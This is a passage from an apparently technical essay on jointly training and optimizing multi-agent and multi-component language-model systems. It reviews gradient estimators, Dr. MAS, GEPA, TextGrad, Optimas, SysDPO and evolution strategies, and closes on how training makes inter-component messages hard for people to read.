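They also proved that a counterfactual baseline removes the number of agents from the bound. Each agent's baseline is the average reward over the messages that agent might have sent, with the other agents' messages held fixed. In the sender example, it is the number of ones from the other senders plus 0.5. Subtracting it leaves a term that depends only on the sender's own x, and the estimate is 0.25 in every run, as with the pathwise gradient. On the sparse reward, the baseline gives the same estimates as the straight-through rule.

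The developer can therefore remove the other agents' noise without a differentiable interface, but needs to know what would have happened if one agent had sent a different message. We can calculate this in the example, but in a real system the developer has to train a critic on the joint behaviour of all the agents, or repeat runs with one message changed. The theorem assumes that the critic is exact, which a trained critic won't be.

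Even with an exact critic, the agent's own choices add some noise to the gradient estimate. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes this noise. It gives more weight to messages with large log-probability gradients. In an example with three actions, it reduced the variance by about a third compared with the counterfactual baseline. It also made training more stable in StarCraft battles and simulated robot tasks.

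### The number of perturbed quantities

A developer rarely needs to know the gradient to within a tenth at each step, because errors also average out over many small updates. How fast the system can learn despite the noise matters more. In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated this speed for a simple network with N inputs and M outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

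They compared three training methods. Direct gradient descent uses the exact gradient of the error on each example. Node perturbation, a form of REINFORCE, adds a little random noise to each of the M outputs and compares the error with and without the noise. If the error falls, the method changes the weights to move the outputs in the direction of the noise, and if the error rises, it moves them the other way. Weight perturbation does the same but adds the noise to all MN weights.

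With the best learning rate for each method, node perturbation was slower than direct gradient descent by a factor of M, the number of outputs, and weight perturbation was slower than node perturbation by a factor of N, the number of inputs. For a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, node perturbation would be about 25 times slower than direct gradient descent, and weight perturbation about 500 times slower. This is because a random change to D quantities mostly points away from the gradient. The noise is typically about √D times as large as the useful part, so averaging it away takes about D samples.

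This result is encouraging for language models. When a developer trains the query writer with a score-function estimator, the random choices are the fragments of the query. Backpropagation inside the model computes how each parameter affects the probabilities of those fragments, even if there are billions of parameters. The estimator's variance and the number of samples it needs therefore depend on the number of uncertain choices in the query, not on the size of the model. Werfel and colleagues likewise note that node perturbation can perform about as well as direct gradient descent in very large networks, as long as there are few outputs.

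The factor of D is also close to a worst case. It applies when every direction matters equally, and the slowdown grows less quickly with D if a few directions account for most of the possible improvement. With the same, sufficiently small learning rate, all three methods reduce the error at the same speed. The noisier methods take longer because they become unstable at the larger learning rates that direct gradient descent can use.

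### Dr. MAS and the shared baseline

GRPO can also make joint training unstable because it calculates each agent's advantage from the average and standard deviation of scores across the whole group of runs. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that this instability can arise when a system calls some agents more often than others.

Suppose a system answers a question eight times and gets seven answers right. The average score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The system called its search agent in two of those runs, and one of them was the failure. If we use the average and standard deviation of all eight runs, the search agent's advantages are 0.38 for the success and −2.65 for the failure. If we use only the two runs in which it acted, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are 1 and −1.

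Lemma 4.2 of the paper gives the general result. The average squared size of an agent's gradient is the average squared size of the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²,

plus a correction for any correlation between the rewards and the size of the log-probability gradients. Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the whole group, and μ_k and σ_k are the same quantities for the steps in which agent k acted. Feng and colleagues report that the correction is often much smaller than the main term. In the example, the factor is about 3.6. Factors much larger than 1 can cause sudden, oversized updates.

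The remedy, also called Dr. MAS, uses μ_k and σ_k for agent k, which makes the factor equal to 1. If every component acts exactly once per run, as in our search system, these statistics already match the group's and the remedy changes nothing. The lemma therefore describes a problem caused by calling agents irregularly, whether they exchange text or vectors.

They tested the remedy on a mathematics system with two agents, a solver and a verifier, and on a search system with three agents. Only the final result was rewarded. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

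| Task and model size | Single agent, GRPO | Agents' weights | Several agents, GRPO | Several agents, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 55.9 | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 55.9 | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 56.6 | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 56.6 | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | 32.5 | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
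| Search, 3 billion | 32.5 | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | 42.1 | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7 billion | 42.1 | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The abstract reports relative gains over GRPO of 5.6 percent on mathematics and 15.2 percent on search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Three quarters of the search gain comes from the last row, where training with GRPO led the system to stop calling its search agent. The average gain in the other three search settings was only 1.8 points.

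That last row supports both sides. Joint training with a standard method made a system of three separate models perform much worse than a single model, which would put developers off. But two extra statistics per agent fixed this. Using only each agent's own standard deviation raised accuracy from 28.0 to 42.9 percent.

The results also extend the evidence against (3) to larger models than those in the main NeuroMAS experiments. Separate models with up to 8 billion parameters learned together from one final reward and beat a single trained model, though some of the advantage may come from the extra model calls. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve credit assignment between agents and that they tested only two kinds of workflow.

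### How many bits a run provides

Counting the information in each run is another way to see why crossing the boundary takes more samples. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the reward is only pass or fail, a run provides at most one bit about how to improve, and reaches that maximum only if the system succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, the average is about 0.08 bits. In the 11-sender example, the number of ones provides about 2.8 bits per run, and the sparse reward provides about 0.006.

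Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares this with supervised learning, where training supplies the right next fragment at every position, so the information grows with the length of the text. If each text contains thousands of fragments, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousand times less information per fragment. In one of the lab's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt.

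The lab inferred that a very small adapter should be able to store everything the model learns. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training its smallest adapter, which had about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all the weights. This is consistent with the claim that outcome rewards provide little information. But the models still improved a great deal at mathematics, so a few hundred thousand bits can be enough for a large gain on a narrow task.

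The philosopher Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimated that during most of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, it receives about 3 bits of information per fragment. He estimated that outcome training on long reasoning provides less than one bit per 10,000 fragments, and less than one bit per million fragments for tasks that take a person more than an hour.

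Ord noted that these numbers are upper limits and that a model may not learn everything available from either kind of training. Rewards for partial success can provide more than one bit, and information about whether the system succeeded may be more useful than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He suggested that reinforcement learning can produce great skill on the tasks it covers, but that the gains will spread less widely to other tasks.

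In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that developers typically need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times more computation when running the model. He based this on OpenAI's published charts. In one, 100 times more training raised a mathematics score from about 33 to 66 percent, while 100 times more computation when running the model raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

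Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much can be concluded from these charts, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis and there were few data points. It also cites an experiment in which a better training method produced more than twice as much improvement as GRPO for each tenfold increase in computation, though on a much smaller scale.

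The shortage of bits does not by itself explain Ord's scaling estimate. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more computation per bit, its curve on such a chart would move sideways but keep the same slope. The slope would fall only if each bit required more computation as training went on. This could happen, because models often write longer answers as they learn to reason.

Both of Ord's essays are about training language models in general. They would apply equally to a single model with no other components, so they do not show that a text interface increases variance or the number of samples needed.

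### Why a small signal can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author calls the argument speculative, suggests that outcome training works because the reward's few bits concern exactly what the developer wants. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most of them concern details that don't affect success. The essay therefore predicts that outcome training will work when a strong model needs only a small change, and that it will be hopeless for teaching language from scratch.

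The essay overstates the case by calling the reward's single bit "all signal". In the sender example, most of the variation in the reward is unrelated to any particular sender's choice. A footnote partly corrects this by noting that the signal may have high variance.

The claim about the starting model is stronger, and we can check it in the sparse version of the sender example. If all 11 senders start at a probability of 0.5, the developer needs 204,600 runs to estimate one sender's gradient to within a tenth. If earlier training has raised each probability to 0.9, the system succeeds 31 percent of the time and the developer needs about 920 runs. NeuroMAS showed a similar pattern on its navigation task, where larger systems did badly when trained from scratch but better when they started from trained adapters.

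Developers can also run many copies of a system at once. With enough computers, 1,000 independent runs take about as long as the slowest one. Thinking Machines Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million runs in 10,400 steps, with 512 runs per step. Parallel runs save time but not computation, and they have to come from a nearly current version of the model. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, language models are very sensitive to runs from outdated versions, and even tiny numerical differences between the text-generation and training software can make training collapse.

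More detailed feedback reduces the number of runs needed. A critic can estimate how much one message contributed, and a process reward scores intermediate steps as well as the final answer. In the earlier GRPO example, the final score doesn't distinguish the second query from the two useless ones, but a process reward for finding the date would. If that reward doesn't match the final measure, though, the query writer may learn to find passages that look relevant but don't help. GEPA, which revises prompts using written feedback on runs, can also need far fewer runs than GRPO.

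### When the cost is a barrier

The number of runs needed is most likely to prevent joint training when each run is slow or expensive. If each run requires a person to spend five minutes reading and answering a message, 1,000 runs take about 83 hours of work. A laboratory experiment could take far longer. A developer with a free local search tool and questions with known answers can automate the same number of runs.

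A low success rate can be just as serious. If a system succeeds once in 100,000 runs, even a large batch may contain no successes, and every run then has an advantage of zero. Adding computers is an expensive solution, and it is usually better to start with a stronger model, begin with easier tasks, or reward partial progress.

All of these conditions can change while the interface stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a model at a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Part of this drop comes from cheaper hardware and more efficient software, which also make training runs cheaper. The estimate is rough and relies on benchmarks, where small models may look better than they are in practice. Stronger starting models also succeed more often, so each run provides more useful information.

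A developer might therefore find joint training too expensive with one model but affordable with its successor, even though the components exchange the same kind of text. Anyone who relies on that expense to keep components separate would have to recalculate it whenever the models, the rewards or the price of computation changed.

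## Joint optimization without gradients

Developers can improve several components together without calculating gradients. They need only a way to propose changes to the system and a way to tell which version gives better results.

For example, the query writer in our search system could write either keywords or full questions, depending on its instructions, and the search tool could match either exact words or meanings. Suppose the developer runs all four combinations on the same test questions and gets these percentages of correct answers.

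| | Tool matches exact words | Tool matches meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 60 | 50 |
| Full questions | 45 | 70 |

The developer keeps the combination that scored 70 percent. This choice changes two components to improve one measure of the final result, so it is joint optimization. Premise (1), that joint optimization needs a gradient to reach every component, is therefore false, whichever kind of gradient the premise refers to.

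Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten components with ten options each have ten billion combinations. Practical methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose which changes to try.

### Written feedback passed backward

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) sends written criticism backward through a system, much as backpropagation sends numbers backward through a network. Suppose the search system gives the wrong year for the Danube question because it retrieved passages about Budapest. A language model first criticizes the final answer. A second call takes this criticism, along with the answer writer's input and output, and explains which passages would have helped. A third uses that explanation to work out what the query should have contained. Further calls turn this into criticism of the query writer's instructions and then rewrite the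 instructions.

Collecting the feedback takes at most one extra model call for each link in the system. Those calls use only inputs and outputs, so the feedback can pass back through a simulator or another company's API.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the word "gradient" a metaphor. A small enough step along a true gradient improves the result, but a written comment may be wrong. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that textual-gradient methods often improve performance, but the analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. TextGrad is therefore evidence against premise (1), but not against premise (2), that no gradient passes through a discrete message.

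Most results in the TextGrad paper come from revising a single text, such as a prompt or a solution to a coding problem. The evidence on larger systems is mixed. *Optimas* tested TextGrad on five systems with several components each, and the score fell on four of them. On questions that need facts from more than one document, the score dropped from 33.8 to 24.9.

Poor credit assignment may be part of the reason. In a test from the same paper, GPT-4o had to predict which of two outputs from a component would lead to the better final result. Even with 20 examples, it was right only 49.5 percent of the time, which is about chance.

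*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) makes credit assignment a separate step. A central critic, also a language model, reads the record of a whole run and assesses each agent's contribution separately. Other model calls turn these assessments into suggested changes, merge the suggestions from several runs, and rewrite each agent's instructions. In one test, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball, each agent controlled one piston and saw only its own part of the scene. LangMARL's lead over TextGrad in average reward grew steadily from 3.7 with 10 pistons to 8.6 with 20, as we would expect if assigning credit separately matters more with more agents.

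### GEPA: revise, rerun and compare

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written feedback with a test of every revision. It starts with a pool containing only the original system, then repeats five steps.

1. Pick a system from the pool and one of its components, taking the components in turn.
2. Run the system on a few training tasks and record the text at each stage.
3. Show a language model the component's instructions, the record, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler, and ask for better instructions.
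4. Rerun the same tasks with the new instructions, and discard them unless the average score rises.
5. Test the surviving system on a separate set of validation tasks and add it to the pool.

Because of the fourth step, a wrong diagnosis usually wastes only a few runs. In the first step, GEPA picks among systems that hold the top score on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on many. Across four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the software always revised the system with the best average.

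One of the test systems searches twice before it answers. The original instructions for its second query were a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA replaced this line with instructions to look for documents that the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GEPA had therefore adapted the instructions to what another part of the system tends to return, with no gradient between the two parts.

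The next table compares GEPA with GRPO on systems built around Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each task.

| Task | Original score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
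| Protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

In total, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO. The abstract's figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the 678 runs GEPA needed to find its best instructions on IFBench. Most of GEPA's runs only helped to select among candidates, and the language model that writes the revisions learned from at most a few hundred.

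GRPO might have done better with more training. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs. GRPO also won clearly on competition mathematics, where better instructions may help less than better reasoning.

GEPA also works on models that the developer cannot train. It raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad reached 59.1, a much better result than in the *Optimas* tests.

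### Local rewards that agree with the final score

Running a whole system to test one changed component is wasteful if the developer can predict the effect. *Optimas* trains a local reward function for each component, which scores an output without running the rest of the system. Its training aims at an alignment property. For a component's input x and any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻,

if r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻), then E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻].

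Here r is the local reward and R is the final score, averaged over the randomness of the later components. They must rank outputs in the same order but need not be equal.

To train the query writer's local reward, the software samples two queries for one question and runs the later components several times with each. Suppose the first query leads to a right answer in six runs out of eight and the second in two. The software labels the first query as better and adjusts r to reduce

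−log sigmoid(r(first) − r(second)).

This loss is 0.69 if the two queries get equal rewards and 0.13 if the first gets 2 points more.

The developer can then improve each component against its own local reward, training weights with reinforcement learning, ranking candidate prompts, and sampling settings or models. The software keeps a change only if it raises the final score on a small validation set. It updates the local rewards with fresh comparisons as the system changes, since a new answer-writing component may work best with different queries.

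The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this process reaches a point where no change to a single component would raise the final score. That score may not be the highest possible. In the table that opened this section, keywords with exact matching get 60 percent, and changing either component alone lowers the score to 45 or 50. A method that changes one component at a time could stop there and miss the combination that scores 70.

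The table below shows the results on five systems. The last column gives the number of full system runs, or their equivalent, that Optimas used. DSPy is a widely used toolkit for optimizing prompts.

| System | Unoptimized | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 310 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 | 520 |
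| Biomedical retrieval | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 510 |
| Questions across documents | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 2,020 |
| Code generation | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 | 210 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92 percent over the best baseline, but for two systems it does not compare Optimas with the highest competing score in its own results. Using the highest scores reduces the average gain to about 10.6 percent. The gain on product recommendation is also smaller than the variation between runs of the unoptimized system.

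The local rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78 percent of the time on average, ranging from 65 percent for medical questions to 91 percent for code. They also reflected peculiarities of the final score. In the system for questions that span documents, the final score penalizes extra words, so the answer writer's local reward came to favour short answers and the optimized prompt limited their length. A local reward of this kind steers a component towards a better final score, even though the component trains without the rest of the system.

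### Preferences between whole runs

Wang and colleagues' method, SysDPO, extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains one model to make preferred outputs more probable than rejected ones. SysDPO trains a system of components and requires only a judgement about which of two complete runs gave the better result. It still uses gradients inside each component, but none crosses an interface.

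In the earlier system, where a language model writes captions for an image generator, let D_k be the log-probability of component k's part of the preferred run minus that of its part of the rejected run, compared with the same difference before training. The loss for one pair of runs is

−log sigmoid(β × (D_captions + D_images)),

where β controls how far the components may move from their original behaviour. The gradient for each component is the gradient of its own D_k multiplied by a number that both components share. That number shrinks as the sum grows. If the language model has already learned to make the preferred captions much more probable, the image generator therefore gets a smaller update from that pair.

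Wang and colleagues trained the pair on 6,000 comparisons. An automatic scorer preferred sequences of images in which a quality such as brightness increased in the right order and in even steps. The table shows how often the system got the order right.

| Method | Correct order (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32 |
| Training only the image generator | 38 |
| Training only the language model | 65 |
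| No training, best of four attempts | 67 |
| Training both | 73 |

Choosing the best of four attempts, without changing any component, did nearly as well as joint training. But it requires four attempts and a scorer for each use, while the jointly trained system needs one attempt.

Many datasets record only final outputs, so Wang and colleagues also developed a version that samples likely intermediate messages during training. They tested it on two small language models with separate weights, where the first drafts an answer and the second refines it. The system's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 12.8 percent of the time before training, 16.6 percent after separate training on the same data, and 19.8 percent after joint training. Training only the second model on the system's preferences gave 18.1 percent. The difference between that result and joint training is about three of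 the 193 test questions, so it is weak evidence that training both models was better.

### Random changes to the weights

Evolution strategies change the weights at random and keep more of the changes that helped. If θ contains all the weights, the software creates N versions of the system by adding a different set of small random numbers ε to each. It runs every version, converts its score to Z (the number of standard deviations above or below the average), and updates the weights by

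θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Z ε,

where α is the learning rate. Changes that came with high scores have positive weight in the sum, and changes that came with low scores have negative weight.

For a system with two language models, θ can include the weights of both. It can also include a threshold such as the 0.70 cutoff for passages, which the score-function estimator could not train without extra randomness. The developer needs only the score of each version, not the probability of any message or the derivatives inside any component. This is a form of zeroth-order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

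Evolution strategies do estimate a gradient, that of the average score over the random changes to the weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows that they use the same identity as the score-function estimator, but draw the weights at random instead of the messages. A defender of premise (1) could therefore say that some gradient reaches every component under evolution strategies, but could not say the same of GEPA.

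*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to train all the weights of seven language models, with only 30 randomly changed versions of a model per update. Researchers had long assumed that random changes would be hopeless for models with billions of weights, because the noise grows with the number of weights changed. The models were trained on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, and were rewarded only for the complete response. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 31.2 to 66.8 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for GRPO with groups of 30. The average gain across the seven models was 36.4 points with evolution strategies and 21.4 with GRPO.

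A re-test was less favourable to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared the methods on two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO but did not repeat their earlier large lead, and the models trained with them lost abilities they had before. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that this loss is inevitable. It found that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable training settings, and it attributes the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets.

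Thirty versions may be enough because only a few directions in the space of weights matter much for fine-tuning. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence for this explanation.

Memory is the other obstacle, since every version needs its own random numbers. EGGROLL, a method by Sarkar and colleagues, builds each random change to a table of weights from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this can reduce 16.8 million random numbers to 8,192. EGGROLL trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies when the number of versions was large, and was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) replaced its two test runs per random change with one. They tested this variant in 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters. For the same training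 time, it was significantly better than the original in 11 settings and significantly worse in none.

These experiments trained one language model at a time. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) comes closer to a compound system because it applies zeroth-order training to an agent that searches, visits web pages and runs code. Sarkar and colleagues suggest evolution strategies for end-to-end systems with non-differentiable components, but their experiments with language models do not include such a system. The mathematics also applies to several models trained together, though each model's random changes would add noise to the estimates for the others.

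### Selection by a product metric

A team can select components by their effect on the final result without any training algorithm. Each week, the developers of a search product might try a new prompt, another company's model or a different search tool. They keep the change if a product metric rises, such as the share of users who accept the answer, and build the next week's changes on the version they kept. After many rounds, every component has been kept because it worked well with the others.

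Developers can choose components by testing how well they work together, whatever the interface between them, because this method uses only the test results. They cannot alter a closed search engine, but they can replace it with one that works better with their query-writing component. If many customers choose search engines this way, suppliers also have a commercial reason to change their products to do better in these tests.

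Selection is slow because results are noisy. If one version is right 60 percent of the time and another 65 percent, the team needs about 750 runs of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. A product that answers 100,000 questions a day could collect these runs in under half an hour if users reacted immediately, but an internal tool that answers 20 a day would need more than two months.

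Selection is also coarse. The team can test only versions that somebody has made, and it replaces a whole prompt or model even when a small adjustment might work better. Each choice between two versions uses at most one bit of information from the metric.

LLMSelector automatically searches for the best language model for each component. In tests reported in *Optimas*, it raised accuracy on medical questions from 57.5 to 67.9 percent without changing any prompts or weights. This was close to the 69.1 percent that the Optimas method reached. LLMSelector needed about 2,800 runs of the full system.

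### What each method needs

The methods differ most in how much of the system they have to observe. The run counts below come from different tasks, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Method | What it must observe | What it can change | System runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Text at each step and criticism of the result | Prompts and other text | 180 to 2,120 in the Optimas tests |
| GEPA | Text at each step, score and any written feedback | Prompts | 1,839 to 7,051 |
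| Optimas | Each component's inputs and outputs, and the score | Prompts, weights, settings and choice of model | 210 to 2,020 |
| SysDPO | Which of two runs was better, and each component's output probabilities | Weights | 6,000 compared pairs |
| Evolution strategies | The score | Weights and numerical settings | 30 versions per update, each run on many questions |
| Selection by a metric | The score | Anything the team can replace | About 2,800 for LLMSelector |

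An outside developer cannot use SysDPO or evolution strategies on a closed component. The developer can still use the other methods to change the component's prompt, if it accepts one, and a team that selects components by a metric can replace it.

### Whether this stretches the term too far

If comparing a few prompts counts as joint optimization, then almost everyone who builds a product with more than one part is doing it, and the term might no longer describe anything worrying. People who accept premise (1) probably mean a process that adjusts components to one another in fine detail, as backpropagation does with the layers of a network.

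In practice, some of these methods do not optimize components jointly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), most work on improving agent systems optimizes a single component, although recent work covers several.

GEPA and Optimas, however, change several components to raise one score, and such methods are common. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, found that researchers use only three mechanisms at every level of these systems: reflection by language models, reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms. Reflection and evolutionary algorithms can work without gradients. We could define joint optimization narrowly enough to exclude methods like these, which would make premise (1) true by definition. But (3) would then rule out only the narrow kind, and premise (4), that a component loses its modularity only through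 joint optimization, would be much harder to defend, because a component might also lose it through the excluded methods.

The objection is more plausible as a claim about how much pressure joint optimization puts on a component than about whether it puts any. A component is under pressure whenever the final score affects which version of it is kept. The strength of that pressure depends on how many alternatives the score can distinguish and how finely the method can change the component. Twenty choices between two versions use at most 20 bits from the score, while the reinforcement learning experiment in the previous section could use up to 320,000. A few dozen product decisions are therefore unlikely to turn ordinary queries into odd strings that suit one particular answer writer, unless somebody proposes such strings.

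However, more detailed changes do not always distort a component more. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, GRPO sometimes trained it to output a few nonsense symbols unless there was a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Evolution strategies can change every weight, yet they reached similar rewards without this behaviour or any penalty. This result comes from one task with four runs per setting, so it may not generalize.

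The source of the proposals also matters. A language model that rewrites instructions tends to suggest changes that resemble ordinary advice, which are easier to review than random changes to weights. But selecting among readable prompts can still have effects that a reviewer would not expect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to search for instructions that made a model fail, while still requiring them to describe the task correctly. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

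## What joint training does to the meaning of messages

According to premise (4), a component loses its modularity only through joint optimization. Whether people can still state and check each component's role after joint training depends largely on how that training affects the meaning of the messages.

An interface checks only the form of a message. A search tool accepts any line of text, and a tool call must have the right fields with values of the right type. The meaning of a message is how a human reader, or a new receiver that had no part in the training, would interpret it. In NeuroMAS, Lu and colleagues fixed the message format and the parser but let the final reward shape the content.

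Suppose our query writer learns to answer the Danube question by searching for "Vienna bridges history", because the page on bridges that this search engine returns happens to mention the year the ice destroyed one. The query is valid text and good English, and it raises the final score. But a reviewer would read it as a search for information about bridges, and another search engine might return nothing about ice.

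### A question rewriter and a frozen receiver

In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a component much like our query writer. It rewrote clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and sent them to BiDAF, a neural network that picks an answer out of search results. They trained BiDAF first and then froze it, and the rewriter had no access to BiDAF's parameters or gradients.

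The rewriter started as a translation model that had learned to paraphrase English. Buck and colleagues then trained it with REINFORCE and a baseline, using the quality of BiDAF's answer as the reward. The table shows the F1 scores of the answers. The last column shows the scores when the system sent 20 rewrites and a separately trained selector chose among the answers.

| Question sent to BiDAF | One question | Twenty rewrites and a selector |
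|---|---|---|
| Original clue | 34.6 | – |
| Rewrite before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

Most of the gain from 34.6 to 45.6 comes from asking 20 times and choosing a good answer. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 5.8 points with a single rewrite and by 2.7 points with the selector.

The training changed the rewriter's language far more than these gains might suggest. The same team examined the change in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018). One clue was about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi. Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter produced "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?", and 99.8 percent of its rewrites began with "What is name". The average length rose from 6.3 to 11.9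 words. A language model rated the new rewrites as less fluent than both the old ones and the original clues, which had already been stripped of capitals and common words.

Buck and colleagues could explain much of this. Repeating a word makes BiDAF more likely to match it with the search results, and the rewriter mostly repeated informative words. Search engineers have given such words extra weight for decades. The rewriter also invented words, such as "densey" for "dense". BiDAF can still use these because it processes words partly letter by letter.

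Training changed the rewriter's role but did not eliminate it. For a clue that asked which state contains a certain peninsula, the original paraphraser wrote "The cleveland peninsula 40 miles?", which omits what the clue asks for. The trained rewriter's text was worse English but kept more of the question, using the word "state" three times. A reviewer could describe its new role as picking out and repeating important words, and could check that without looking at the answers, though "densey" makes sense only to someone who knows how BiDAF works.

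This counts against (4), because BiDAF stayed frozen and the rewriter still stopped doing the job it was first trained to do.

### Prompts that work but read as nonsense

In a more extreme case, Deng, Wang and colleagues (*RLPrompt*, 2022) trained a small layer inside a frozen language model to write prompts of two or five tokens for a second frozen model. The reward depended only on how well the second model classified or rewrote text.

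On seven classification tasks, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8 percent accuracy, compared with 68.6 percent for prompts written by people. Many of the learned prompts were gibberish. One prompt for changing the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

Deng and colleagues used perplexity to measure how far the prompts were from English. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model would have to choose among for each fragment of text. The learned prompts had an average perplexity of about 254,000 under GPT-2, an early language model, although this varied enormously between prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of only about 50,000 fragments, so it predicted these prompts worse than random guessing would.

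Restricting the layer to fluent prompts cut the perplexity to 82, but the second model did its task much worse. Its score for preserving the content of the original sentence fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The restriction did not make the prompts meaningful either. One fluent prompt for making a sentence more positive was "I love my life (", which a person can read easily but would not guess is an instruction to rewrite something.

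The nonsense prompts also worked on language models that were not used in the training, including models of a different type. A developer who checks messages only by swapping in another language model could therefore fail to notice that people can't understand them.

Deng and colleagues ran these experiments only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The results also depend on how the method proposes prompts. GEPA's prompts, for example, stay readable because a language model writes them.

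### Early experiments with two agents

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups studied what messages come to mean when small networks learn to communicate. These networks were far weaker than current language models, but the experiments were simple enough that researchers could tell exactly what the messages meant.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. One agent had to find out two of an object's attributes, such as colour and shape, by questioning another agent that could see the object. They exchanged two questions and two answers, each a single symbol with no initial meaning. REINFORCE trained both agents on a shared reward.

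| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answering agent remembers the first round | Correct on new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4 |

The agents got every training object right in all three versions. With 64 answer symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, which failed on objects it had not seen. With 12 symbols, the second answer could not be understood without the first. Each symbol consistently stood for one attribute or value only in the third version. Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time in that version, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

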